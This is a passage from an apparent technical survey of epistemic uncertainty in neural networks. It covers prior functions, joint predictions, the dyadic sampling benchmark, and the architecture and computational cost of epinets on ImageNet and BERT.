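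The inner product cᵢ·cⱼ is the correlation between the shifts of labels i and j as the index varies. Real noise is independent across labels, but a short index produces slightly correlated noise. The correlation vanishes only as the index length goes to infinity.

The theorem explains how a loss on single labels can lead to good joint predictions. Each index fits all its labels with one function, so predictions at different inputs vary together in the right way. However, the theorem is a limit result for linear models that assumes a known noise level, a correct prior and perfect optimisation, and it gives no convergence rate for a finite index. Later work proves guarantees for a finite index when earlier results influence which data the program collects. For deep networks, the evidence for fixed random priors and noisy targets is mainly experimental.

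### Experiments with prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer tested prior functions on problems where random behaviour almost never earns a reward. The simplest is a grid of N by N cells. A program starts in the top left corner, falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, so every strategy except always moving right earns zero or less. A program that explores by making occasional random moves needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts to find the reward.

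One experiment compared three ensembles of 20 networks on N-by-N grids, with N up to 60 and five random seeds. All three ensembles trained on resampled data. The first had no other source of variety, the second also pulled each network's weights towards their own random starting values, and the third added prior functions. Only the ensemble with prior functions could handle large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³.

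Without prior functions, the ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, like the resampled models in the earlier example of the arm that rarely pays. Prior functions make it likely that some member overestimates the value of an unvisited cell enough for the program to visit it.

Pulling the weights towards random values hardly helped, although in a linear model it is equivalent to adding a prior function. The researchers suggest that a network has so many weights that varying them gives poor control over the output. Starting weights also affect how well the network trains, and using a separate prior function lets them be chosen to help training.

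The results on harder tasks were similar. In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and earned a reward only while the pole was balanced near the centre. Of the four methods tested, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward. Prior functions also made a large difference on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, but that result comes from only three seeds. These experiments are strong evidence that the disagreement helped exploration, but they did not measure how closely it matched a posterior.

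### When noisy targets help

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues separated the effects of prior functions and bootstrapping by comparing ensembles with neither, with prior functions only, and with both. In linear regression, an infinitely large ensemble with both and the right settings matches the posterior exactly.

Tuning the variance of the prior function can partly make up for missing target noise. In the worked example, prior functions alone gave a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.2, and raising the prior variance from 1 to 5 would correct this. But an input with 99 observations would need a prior variance of 100, so no single value is right for a data set that contains both inputs.

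The paper turns this problem into a lower bound. For T observations, an ensemble that has the right mean but uses only prior functions differs from the posterior, in expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, by at least

½ Σᵢ ln( (1 + Tγ̄) / (1 + Tγᵢ) )

Here γᵢ is the expected signal-to-noise ratio of one observation in direction i, and γ̄ is the average over directions. The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal. For two separate inputs that receive, on average, 4 and 99 of 103 observations, the bound is about 0.85, which is as large as the error from misplacing the mean of a Gaussian by 1.3 standard deviations.

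Experiments with neural networks showed much the same pattern. On artificial classification problems with 100-dimensional inputs, none of the ensembles predicted single labels detectably better than one network. Prior functions greatly improved joint predictions. Bootstrapping added nothing when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they used the same settings for all problems. It also improved joint predictions when they flipped a quarter of the training labels in one of the two classes, which made some labels much noisier than others.

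On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, bootstrapping gave ensembles of ten networks no advantage over well-tuned prior functions. Leaving out a random half of the data for each network made predictions worse. When a quarter of the images in five of the classes were given wrong labels, prior functions hardly helped, but leaving out 10% or 25% of the data for each network clearly improved joint predictions. The researchers suspect that their random image networks were unsuitable as prior functions in this case.

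These results help explain why resampling made deep ensembles worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' earlier experiments. Those ensembles were small, and the tests scored single predictions. Resampling leaves out some of the data for each network, and it helps mainly with joint predictions when noise is uneven. The hypermodel bandit results fit this account loosely, since added noise helped only when the observations were very noisy.

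Prior functions and noisy targets can both matter for choosing actions, even in a tiny problem. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on a linear bandit with four actions whose rewards had different noise levels. Regret was by far the highest with neither method, much lower with prior functions alone, and lowest with both. The simulated ensembles were infinitely large, so the differences were not due to having too few members.

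Osband and colleagues used prior functions without bootstrapping in their main classification experiments. They argue that identical images almost always have the same label, so there is little noise to represent. This is reasonable, since the shift σ c·z disappears when σ is zero, but their theorem covers a form of training that these experiments did not use.

### Choosing the prior function

Recent theory explains why a random function that training only partly cancels should measure uncertainty in a nonlinear network. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate a fixed random network at the training inputs. Its remaining error at other inputs is used to measure how novel those inputs are. The trained network cancels the random one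 in the same way that L cancels a prior function, but without any labels.

They prove that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of ordinary trained networks. If the random network is constructed in a special way from the gradients of the imitating network, the errors become exact draws from a Bayesian posterior centred on zero. Adding one of these draws to the posterior mean gives a posterior sample. In a small test with ten training points, the measured quantities moved closer together as the networks widened.

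The same theory explains why plain ensembles of neural networks disagree, while linear ensembles with a strictly convex loss do not. A very wide network can fit the data in many ways, and training changes its starting function only as far as the data require, so the starting function acts as a built-in prior function. However, infinitely wide networks do not learn new features, so this equivalence may fail for networks of practical size.

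The shape of the prior function also matters. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, trained models on three clusters of points along a line. When the prior was a random ReLU network, the usual choice, the uncertainty nearly vanished in the gaps between clusters. The random networks were almost straight lines over this range, so training that cancelled them at the clusters also cancelled most of their disagreement in the gaps.

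Their alternative is a sum of cosine waves with random frequencies. The designer chooses a length scale, which determines how quickly the waves vary. They tested it on eight standard regression data sets. In each test they sorted the data points by one input variable and withheld the middle third. The table gives the average results. The detection score is the chance that a badly predicted input from the withheld third receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

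| Method | Detection score | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU prior function | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine prior function, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The cosine prior was clearly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. The plain ensemble was better at indicating how large an error would be, although the researchers measured errors against another network's predictions because the true values were unknown. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is probably more important for exploration. The 0.844 figure comes from the best setting tried, and doubling the length scale reduced it to 0.802.

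The prior scale also needs careful tuning. When Osband and colleagues varied it on artificial problems, joint predictions got worse if the scale was too small or too large, but predictions of single labels were better at smaller scales. On ImageNet, performance fell quickly once the scale became too large. Tuning the scale on single labels alone may therefore leave too little disagreement.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the training targets include the network's own predictions of later rewards. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that the learned part of the network then learns from the true reward plus a discounted difference between two values of the prior function, which acts as random noise. They removed this noise by training separate networks to predict the reward, to cancel the prior function and to carry the remaining uncertainty back from later states. In tests on a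 simulated cart and pole, using separate networks made the predicted rewards more accurate and the uncertainty estimates better at identifying rarely visited states.

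## Epistemic neural networks and the test of joint predictions

Osband and colleagues define an epistemic neural network, or ENN, as a network f(x, z) that takes an input x and an index z, together with a reference distribution for z. The index can enter the calculation anywhere, whereas a hypermodel uses it to generate the parameters of a base network. Ensembles, dropout networks and hypermodels are all ENNs.

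This definition sets no standard of quality, so a network whose output varies arbitrarily with the index is also an ENN. To tell good ENNs from bad ones, Osband and colleagues score the networks' joint predictions, the probabilities they give to whole combinations of labels.

### How an index produces a joint prediction

For each index, a classification ENN gives every possible label a probability. Its joint prediction for τ inputs is

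P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = E_z [ p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z) ]

where p(y | x, z) is the probability of label y for input x under index z, and E_z is an average over the reference distribution. The calculation multiplies the label probabilities under each index and then averages the products. In practice, a program averages over a sample of indices. An ordinary network has no index, so its joint prediction is just the product of its separate predictions.

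Suppose two people label the drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. If the drawing is ambiguous, a good ENN gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.5 under every index. If the drawing is clear to people but unfamiliar to the network, the ENN might predict a rabbit with certainty when z is positive and a duck with certainty when z is negative. The two cases give these joint predictions:

| First answer | Ambiguous: second is "rabbit" | Ambiguous: second is "duck" | Unfamiliar: second is "rabbit" | Unfamiliar: second is "duck" |
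|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rabbit" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Duck" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

In both cases, the predicted probability that each person, taken alone, will answer "rabbit" is 0.5. But once the first person answers "rabbit", the probability that the second will agree stays at 0.5 for the ambiguous drawing and rises to 1 for the unfamiliar one.

The joint log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the labels that occurred, so lower is better. Suppose ten people label the drawing and all answer "rabbit". A model that treats the answers as independent gives this outcome a probability of 0.5 to the tenth power, for a loss of 10 ln 2, or about 6.93. A model that treats the label as fixed but unknown gives it a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Treating the label as fixed when the answers are independent also leads to a high loss,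 as the table shows.

| Probability of "rabbit" | Loss if all ten answer "rabbit" | Loss if five answer "rabbit" and five "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 under every index | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| 0.9 under half the indices, 0.1 under the rest | 1.75 | 12.04 |
| 1 under half the indices, 0 under the rest | 0.69 | Infinite |

The ordinary log-loss scores one label at a time, so it cannot distinguish these models. It is 0.69 per label for all three, whatever people answer.

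Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, explain the difference in terms of updating. By the chain rule of probability, the joint log-loss is the sum of the losses from predicting each label after learning the earlier ones. For the unfamiliar drawing, the loss is 0.69 on the first label and zero on the other nine. The joint loss therefore measures how well a model adapts to new labels, while the ordinary loss measures how well it predicts without updating. Kirsch and colleagues recommend the joint loss only for systems that keep learning during use.

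### Are ENNs more general than Bayesian neural networks?

Osband and colleagues define a Bayesian neural network as a base network plus a distribution over its parameters. They prove that an epistemic neural network (ENN) can reproduce the joint predictions of any Bayesian neural network, but some ENNs have no Bayesian equivalent with the same base network.

The proof of the first claim uses an index with one number per parameter. A standard construction turns this index into a draw from any given distribution over the parameters, and the base network then runs with those parameters. The result is a hypermodel whose function g can be as complicated as necessary.

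A single counterexample is enough to prove the second claim. The base network f(x) = θ·x has no constant term, so it always returns zero at x = 0. The ENN θ·x + cz adds a random offset, so it returns cz at x = 0, which no distribution over θ can reproduce.

However, the counterexample fails if the base network includes a constant term b, because a Gaussian b has the same effect as cz. Similarly, any ENN can be treated as a larger base network whose parameters include z as a set of random biases. If the trained parameters are fixed and z is drawn from the reference distribution, the resulting distribution over parameters makes this larger network a Bayesian neural network under the same definition.

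So the theorem shows only that a designer gains freedom relative to a fixed base network, not that ENNs can represent a kind of uncertainty that Bayesian neural networks cannot. The added freedom is useful in practice because the random part can sit outside a large pretrained network and be much smaller than it.

### Why decisions can need joint predictions

Joint predictions matter when the value of a decision depends on several labels together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends two films out of four and succeeds if the visitor enjoys at least one. There are two equally common types of visitor, and the website cannot tell which type a visitor is.

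| Probability of enjoying | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Type B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films 3 and 4 have the best averages, but a visitor of either type has about a 13% chance of disliking both. Films 1 and 2 have lower averages, yet almost every visitor will enjoy one of them. Choosing a batch of molecules to test in a laboratory is a similar problem, and *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) applies ENNs to it.

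Osband and colleagues prove that for some decisions, perfect predictions of single labels lead to choices no better than random. With two labels, the decision amounts to a game in which a player guesses how each of two people will label the unfamiliar drawing. The player wins 1 if exactly one guess is right and 0 otherwise. Since the two people will give the same answer, guessing "rabbit" for one and "duck" for the other always wins.

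Suppose the player relies on a model that multiplies its separate predictions. It gives each of the four combinations of answers a probability of 0.25, so every pair of guesses has a 0.5 chance of containing exactly one right guess. All four pairs look equally good, so the player picks one at random and wins 0.5 on average, even though 1 was attainable.

The theorem covers any number of labels, but with τ labels the random choice already earns 1 − 1/τ. For ten labels that is 0.9, so the player loses much less. The theorem also shows only that such decisions exist. If the reward is a sum of separate amounts for each label, single-label predictions are enough, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages. One example is sorting photographs and being paid for each one sorted correctly.

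A companion theorem gives a guarantee in the other direction. Let P be the exact posterior's joint prediction, P̂ the model's, and r a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the labels. If â is the best action according to P̂, then

E[ r(â) ] ≥ max E[ r(a) ] − √( 2 E[ KL(P ‖ P̂) ] )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the maximum is over all actions. The reasoning is short. If P̂ is close to P, the model misjudges each action's expected reward by at most √(KL/2). In the worst case, it underrates the best action and overrates the chosen one by this amount, which makes a total loss of √(2KL).

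The guarantee holds for every reward function, but it is useful only when predictions are very accurate. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the divergence must be at most 0.005. In the guessing game, the divergence is ln 2, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 1.18, more than the whole range of the reward. The divergence is also impossible to compute on real data, because nobody has the exact posterior. The joint log-loss differs from the divergence by an unknown constant that is the same for every model. A benchmark can therefore rank models but cannot show how much reward their errors could lose.

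### Joint predictions in learning by trial

When a program learns from the outcomes of its own actions, joint predictions matter even if each action has its own separate reward. Wen and colleagues describe a bandit in which all arms but one pay out half the time. The remaining arm pays either always or never, with equal probability. A player should try this arm first, since a single pull shows whether it is the best. Predictions for one pull at a time cannot identify it, because the predicted payout of every arm is 0.5, so a player who relies on them needs a number of pulls roughly proportional to the number of arms. Joint predictions for two pulls of the same arm are enough to distinguish it from the others.

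Wen and colleagues also prove a bound on regret for a version of Thompson sampling. Before each pull, the program draws τ imaginary outcomes for every arm from its joint prediction. It then samples success rates that could have produced these outcomes and pulls the arm with the highest rate. If the joint predictions have a divergence of at most ε from the exact ones, then after T pulls of K arms,

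Regret(T) ≤ √( ½ K T ln K ) + ( K/√(2τ) + √(2ε) ) T

The √T term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The other terms grow in proportion to T and vanish only if the program predicts long sequences of outcomes accurately. With ten arms, K/√(2τ) falls to 0.1 per pull only at τ = 5,000, and the usual benchmark uses just ten labels. Sampling success rates can also take a lot of computation.

Wen and colleagues also prove a result about programs that update their parameters without going back over old data. Even if such a program has to predict only the next label each time, it must store the information the data provide about later labels jointly. If its total remaining prediction error is at most ε, its parameters must retain all but ε of that information.

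### Why random batches fail, and dyadic sampling

*Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, Sun and Grosse, 2020) proposed measuring predicted correlations directly. According to Wen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues objected that joint likelihood scores add little information in practice because single-label scores almost entirely determine them. Wen and colleagues reply that joint log-loss guarantees good decisions, while single-label loss does not, and that joint log-loss applies to classification as well as regression.

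But for randomly chosen inputs, the objection is largely right. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. If there are 10,000 coins and each test batch is ten tosses of randomly chosen coins, only about 0.45% of batches contain the same coin twice. In all the others, the tosses are independent given what is known, so a model that can never learn from a toss gets a perfect score on those batches.

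Inputs with many dimensions cause the same problem, because two random inputs are usually only weakly related. In a test with logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no outcomes, Osband and colleagues compared the best possible predictions with those of a model that always gives each outcome an independent probability of 0.5. With five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 inputs did not separate the two by a factor of two.

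Repeating one input throughout the batch makes the labels depend on one another, but it lets a different kind of bad model pass. A model that gives all the coins one shared, unknown bias predicts perfectly on batches that toss a single coin, even though a few heads from one coin would wrongly raise its predicted probability of heads for every other coin.

In dyadic sampling, the test program instead draws two inputs at random and fills a batch of ten by picking one of the two with equal probability each time. A model scores well only if its predictions link labels of the same input without wrongly linking labels of different inputs. In the logistic regression test, batches of ten were enough to identify the best model at every input dimension tried.

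### Weaknesses of the dyadic test

A model could exploit the exact repeats by assigning each distinct image file its own random guess and reusing that guess for identical files. It would link the right labels without having learned anything about what makes pictures similar. Osband and colleagues raise this possibility in the ENN paper and respond with a variant of the test that randomly crops and flips each copy, so that no two images in a batch need be identical. On ImageNet, all the models had higher losses on this variant, but their ranking stayed much the same, so file matching is unlikely to explain the good scores. The variant does not test whether a model links the labels of different but related pictures, such as two photographs of the same rare breed of dog.

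Tests on pairs can also miss relationships among three or more inputs. Suppose each of three labels is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two labels are independent, so a model that treats all three as independent passes the dyadic test. Osband and colleagues argue that pairs usually suffice, because a Gaussian distribution over functions depends only on its means and pairwise covariances. But they concede that a model could do very well on dyadic batches and very poorly on a full joint test.

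The theorem about decisions therefore does not apply directly to dyadic scores, because it concerns the inputs of the decision itself, such as the 200 advertisements a website can show, whereas the benchmark uses random pairs. The link between the two is empirical. In the synthetic tests, dyadic sampling with 100-dimensional inputs ranked the methods much as random batches with two-dimensional inputs did, and that earlier ranking had predicted performance on bandits. Across seven methods, dyadic scores on synthetic problems also correlated at 0.94 with scores on ten real data sets. This is reasonable support for using the test to screen methods, though seven is a small number.

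Another difficulty with real data is that most data sets have only one label per input. In the synthetic problems, the program draws a new label each time an input appears, so an ambiguous input can receive different labels. On real images, it copies the one recorded label. Suppose a batch contains five copies each of two ambiguous drawings. A model that correctly predicts 0.5 under every index has a loss of 6.93, while one that wrongly treats both labels as fixed but unknown has a loss of 1.39. With copied labels, the test therefore favours models that treat all uncertainty as epistemic.

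The problem is small if label noise is as rare in image benchmarks as Osband and colleagues argue, but the noise may be more common than that. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested methods on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs with about fifty human labels each. For the median method, disagreement among the labellers accounted for about 31% of the expected log-loss.

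Kirsch and colleagues criticise the dyadic test for measuring only how a model updates on two fixed inputs. They propose a harder test, which compares updating through joint predictions with retraining. Joint predictions allow an update without retraining by reweighting, which gives more weight to the versions of the network that predicted the new labels well. They tried this with a dropout network on handwritten digits, using 10,000 random versions and five new labels at a time. When they chose especially informative examples, retraining raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on average, while reweighting lowered it by 5.7 points. With random examples, retraining added 1.8 points and reweighting made no difference.

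This small experiment covered only one method, dropout, which is known to approximate the posterior badly. It still points to a real difficulty with reweighting, which can only use the versions already drawn. A few informative labels may rule out nearly all of them, and a good score on pairs of inputs gives little assurance that enough would remain.

### Rival measures of epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers measure epistemic uncertainty without using joint predictions. A common measure is mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions. A prediction's entropy is its expected log-loss if its probabilities are correct. For an ensemble, mutual information equals the disagreement score of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divided by the number of members. Another measure is the variance of predictions across versions,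 which *Can we trust our models?* (2026) prefers because it suits a wider range of methods. Gillis and Trappenberg describe attempts to choose a measure by setting formal requirements, such as that it be zero when the posterior has narrowed to a single model.

These measures describe how much a model's versions disagree, but not whether that disagreement is appropriate. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information is only an estimate of how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and can be very inaccurate. If all versions make the same mistake, mutual information is zero even though more data would change the prediction. They propose deriving the measure of uncertainty from the decision and its loss, which gives variance for squared error and entropy for log-loss. Joint log-loss fits this approach fairly well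 because it has a proven connection to decisions about a batch of labels.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show that an ensemble can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when its networks make the same mistake. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillated rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so the ensemble reported low epistemic uncertainty and attributed its errors to noise. The researchers conclude that no method based on disagreement can give a complete estimate, because it has no access to the truth. Scoring this ensemble on held-out labels would at least penalise it for the errors, but would not show a user whether a particular prediction is unreliable.

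Paplhám and colleagues tested whether common evaluations of epistemic uncertainty agree. They ranked 14 methods by how well each one's estimates identified excess error, the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. They compared this ranking with those from three other tasks. On CIFAR-10H, they measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

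| Task | Rank correlation with the excess-error ranking |
|---|---|
| Declining to predict on risky inputs | 0.96 |
| Choosing which inputs to label next | 0.18 |
| Detecting images from a similar but different data set | 0.18 |
| Detecting images from very different data sets | 0.04 |

Part of the disagreement is unavoidable, because the tasks have different ideal solutions. Detecting unfamiliar images depends on how common an input is in each data set, whatever its label. Choosing what to label depends on how much a label would improve predictions elsewhere. On a group of real-world image collections, labelling the inputs with the largest true excess error worked about as well as labelling random ones, or worse. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. They did not include joint log-loss, so it is unclear how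 closely its ranking would match the rankings from any of these tasks.

Collecting several independent labels per input would remove the problem of copied labels, and two methods train on such data. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question. If seeing one answer changes the prediction for the other, as with the unfamiliar drawing, the model lacked knowledge. When the pair predictions are accurate on average, this change provably limits how far a single prediction can be from the true probability. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to k answers and guarantees that the estimated aleatoric uncertainty matches the true average. The data required grows with the number of possible combinations of k labels, which is already a million for pairs of labels from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

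## The epinet: adding uncertainty to an existing network

An epinet is a small network that takes as input an index and some of a base network's internal values, and adds its output to the base network's output. Osband and colleagues introduced it in the paper that defined epistemic neural networks. Unlike a hypermodel, an epinet does not change the base network's parameters, so a designer can attach one to a large network that is already trained.

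The combined network is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(sg[φ(x)], z) + σᴾ(sg[φ(x)], z)

Here μ(x) is the base network's output and φ(x) is its features, which are values from inside the base, usually from its last hidden layer. The epinet has a learnable part, σᴸ, and a prior network, σᴾ, which is a prior function with fixed random weights. The symbol sg is the stop-gradient, which matters only during training.

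### One input, step by step

Suppose the base network has to classify the rabbit-or-duck drawing and the index has two numbers. The network gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

1. The base network gives both classes a score of 0, which means a probability of 0.5 each.
2. The program copies the features from the last hidden layer.
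3. The stop-gradient marks these features as constants without changing their values.
4. The program draws an index, say z = (1, −0.5), and appends it to the features to form one longer list.
5. The small learnable network turns this list into a table with one row per class and one column per index number. Let the row for "rabbit" be (0.6, −0.8) and the row for "duck" (−0.4, 0.2).
6. The dot product of each row with the index gives one correction per class: 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for "rabbit" and −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5 for "duck".
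7. The prior network produces its own corrections from its fixed random weights, say 0.5 and 0.
8. The sums are 1.5 for "rabbit" and −0.5 for "duck", so under this index the probability of a rabbit is 0.88.

With the same tables, the opposite index, (−1, 0.5), would reverse every correction and give a probability of 0.12. The two indices give different probabilities, which marks the uncertainty as epistemic.

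Steps 4 to 6 amount to the formula

σᴸ(φ, z) = g([φ, z])ᵀ z

where [φ, z] is the combined list and g is the small network. The index appears twice, and each appearance has its own effect. Because of the final dot product, an index of all zeros gives no correction and returns the base network's own prediction. If the index appeared only there, the corrections would be linear in z, and the scores would follow a bell curve, as in a last-layer hypermodel. Since the index also passes through the hidden units of g, the table itself changes from one index to the next, and the scores can follow other distributions.

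### Training with the base or after it

Training works as described earlier. Each step samples some labelled examples and some indices, and computes the loss on every example-index pair. For classification, the loss on a pair is −ln p(y | x, z), plus a penalty on large parameters.

The program takes the logarithm separately for each index, so every version of the network has to fit the labels on its own, even if the versions' average prediction is already good.

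In joint training, each step updates both the base network and the learnable part of the epinet. Because of the stop-gradient, the loss affects the base network's parameters only through the base output μ(x), not through the epinet's use of the features. Osband and colleagues found that models trained this way performed well on new data more reliably.

With a pretrained base, the program freezes the base parameters and updates only the epinet. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues trained ResNet image classifiers for 90 passes over the data, then trained an epinet on each for nine. The frozen base still has to process every image to supply the features, but the program doesn't compute gradients for it, so adding the epinet took less than a tenth of the computation used to train the base.

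In a third set-up, *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022) attaches an epinet to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters. The three versions differ as follows.

| | Synthetic problems | ImageNet | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | Two hidden layers of 50 units | ResNet-50 and larger | BERT |
| Training of the base | Together with the epinet | Finished beforehand | Together with the epinet |
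| Input to the learnable part, besides the index | Original input and last hidden layer | Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer |
| Length of the index | 8 | 30 | Tuned |
| Learnable network | Two hidden layers of 15 units | One hidden layer of 50 units | Two layers, 50 hidden units |
| Indices per training step | 8 | 5 | 10 |

In the BERT version, the prior network has fixed weights but takes BERT's features as input, and these features change during training. The prior is therefore not quite a fixed function of the text, although the low learning rate keeps the change slow. The synthetic version avoids this because its prior networks take the original input directly.

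DeepMind has published the code as enn, an open-source Python library built on JAX and Haiku. It represents any epistemic neural network as three functions: one creates the parameters, one draws an index, and one computes an output from the parameters, an input and an index. The loss functions accept any network in this form, so a user can replace an ensemble with an epinet and keep the same training code. The library also includes a notebook that loads a pretrained ImageNet network with its epinet.

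### The size of the ImageNet version

ResNet-50, the smallest base network in the ImageNet experiments, produces 2,048 features. The learnable network takes these features and the 30 index numbers as its 2,078 inputs. Its hidden layer of 50 units needs 2,078 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 103,950 parameters. The output layer produces 30 numbers for each of the 1,000 classes, which takes 50 × 30,000 weights and 30,000 biases, or 1,530,000 parameters. In total, the learnable network has 1,633,950 parameters, about 6% of the 25.6 million in ResNet-50.

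The prior network has two components, and the program adds their outputs. One is a randomly initialised copy of the learnable network. The other is a set of 30 small convolutional networks, one for each index number, which work directly on the pixels. Each has three layers that slide small filters over the image (with 4, 8 and 8 channels) and a final layer that produces 1,000 class scores. The program multiplies each network's scores by the corresponding index number and adds up the results:

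z₁p₁(x) + z₂p₂(x) + … + z₃₀p₃₀(x)

For the usual 224 by 224 pixel images, the 30 networks contain between 2.3 and 6.2 million fixed weights, depending on how the program treats the edges of the image.

| Part | Parameters | Does epinet training change them? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | No |
| Learnable part | 1.6 million | Yes |
| Random copy of the learnable part | 1.6 million | No |
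| 30 convolutional networks | 2.3 to 6.2 million | No |

The whole epinet therefore adds between 22% and 37% to the size of ResNet-50. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) describe both parts of the epinet as several orders of magnitude smaller than the base, but by this count the learnable part is only about 16 times smaller. The epinet is still much smaller than a linear hypermodel. With an index of 30 numbers, a linear hypermodel over all of ResNet-50 would have about 790 million parameters, and one restricted to the last layer would need more than 60 million for its matrix B.

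Most of the saving relative to the last-layer hypermodel comes from the narrow hidden layer, which reduces the 2,048 features to 50 combinations. The learnable part cannot distinguish between images that have the same values for all 50 combinations.

The epinet is a relatively large addition to a small base network. On synthetic problems with ten-dimensional inputs, the base network has 3,202 parameters, the epinet's learnable part has 1,531 and its prior networks have 776, so adding the epinet makes the model about 1.7 times as large. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses an epinet with the same index length and hidden layers in programs that learn by trial and error.

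### The cost of drawing many indices

Neither μ(x) nor φ(x) depends on the index, so the base network needs to run only once per image, as with a last-layer hypermodel. Only the epinet's calculation is repeated for each new index. The convolutional prior networks also run only once per image, because the index is used only afterwards, to weight their outputs in a sum. Dropout and hypermodels over the whole base change the calculation inside the base, so each new version requires another full pass.

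The ImageNet results use 1,000 indices per prediction. Osband and colleagues report that even then the epinet accounts for less than half of all operations, which is consistent with the layer sizes. Each index takes about 3.1 million multiplications, nearly all of them in the output layers of the learnable network and its random copy. A thousand indices take about 3.2 billion, including the calculations done only once per prediction. One pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4.1 billion, so the epinet accounts for about 44% of the total and adds nearly 80% to the computation of the base network alone. One pass through each of 1,000 separate ResNet-50 networks would take about 4.1 trillion multiplications.

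The epinet's calculations for different indices are independent, so parallel hardware can often run them at the same time. In some cases, the extra calculations may not slow prediction.

A designer can also draw fewer indices. Osband and colleagues tried between 10 and 3,000. The epinet predicted single labels no better than the base network at any number. Its joint predictions were better than the base network's even with few indices, and were still improving beyond 1,000. With ten indices, the epinet would add only about 3% to the computation of ResNet-50, but with 3,000 it would need more than twice as much computation as ResNet-50 does.

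### Which settings matter

Osband and colleagues varied one setting at a time, both for the epinet on a frozen ResNet-50 and for the small epinet that they trained together with its base network.

| Setting | Frozen ResNet-50 | Synthetic problems, joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Longer index | Better joint predictions, no consistent gain on single labels | Better joint and single-label predictions |
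| More hidden layers in the epinet | Worse with two than with one | Little effect |
| Penalty on large parameters | Little effect, though a large penalty helped joint predictions | Much worse if very small or very large |
| More indices per training step | Little effect | Not tested |

The researchers suspect that the second hidden layer would perform better on ImageNet with more tuning. The benefit of a longer index agrees with the theory for linear models, where random errors in the estimated variance shrink as the index grows. Each number in the index adds 51,050 trainable parameters to the ImageNet version, so going from 30 numbers to 40 would enlarge the trainable part by almost a third.

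The prior scale also matters (see the section on training), and the best value depends on the application. On ImageNet, a scale of 1 worked well for both components of the prior. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) tested scales of 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 in a model that scores a language model's reasoning steps with several small networks, each with its own random prior. The average results were 55.2, 55.9, 56.5 and 56.1, respectively. The best scale was again in the middle of the range, but the average varied by only 1.3 points across this 500-fold range, without the sharp drop seen on ImageNet at large scales.

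Lowering the temperature after training improved the ImageNet results, especially the joint predictions. The program divides all class scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so values below 1 make each version of the network more confident. Suppose half the versions give "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012. If ten people all answer "rabbit", the joint log-loss falls from 1.75 to 0.82, but if five answer "rabbit" and five "duck", it rises from 12.0 to 22.1.

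Because its labels are copied, the ImageNet test can show only the first of these effects, so some of the benefit of a low temperature may come from the test's design. Lu and colleagues also found that the temperatures tuned on ImageNet made the epinet's probabilities less accurate on both photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50 and artificially corrupted images.

### What the features can hide

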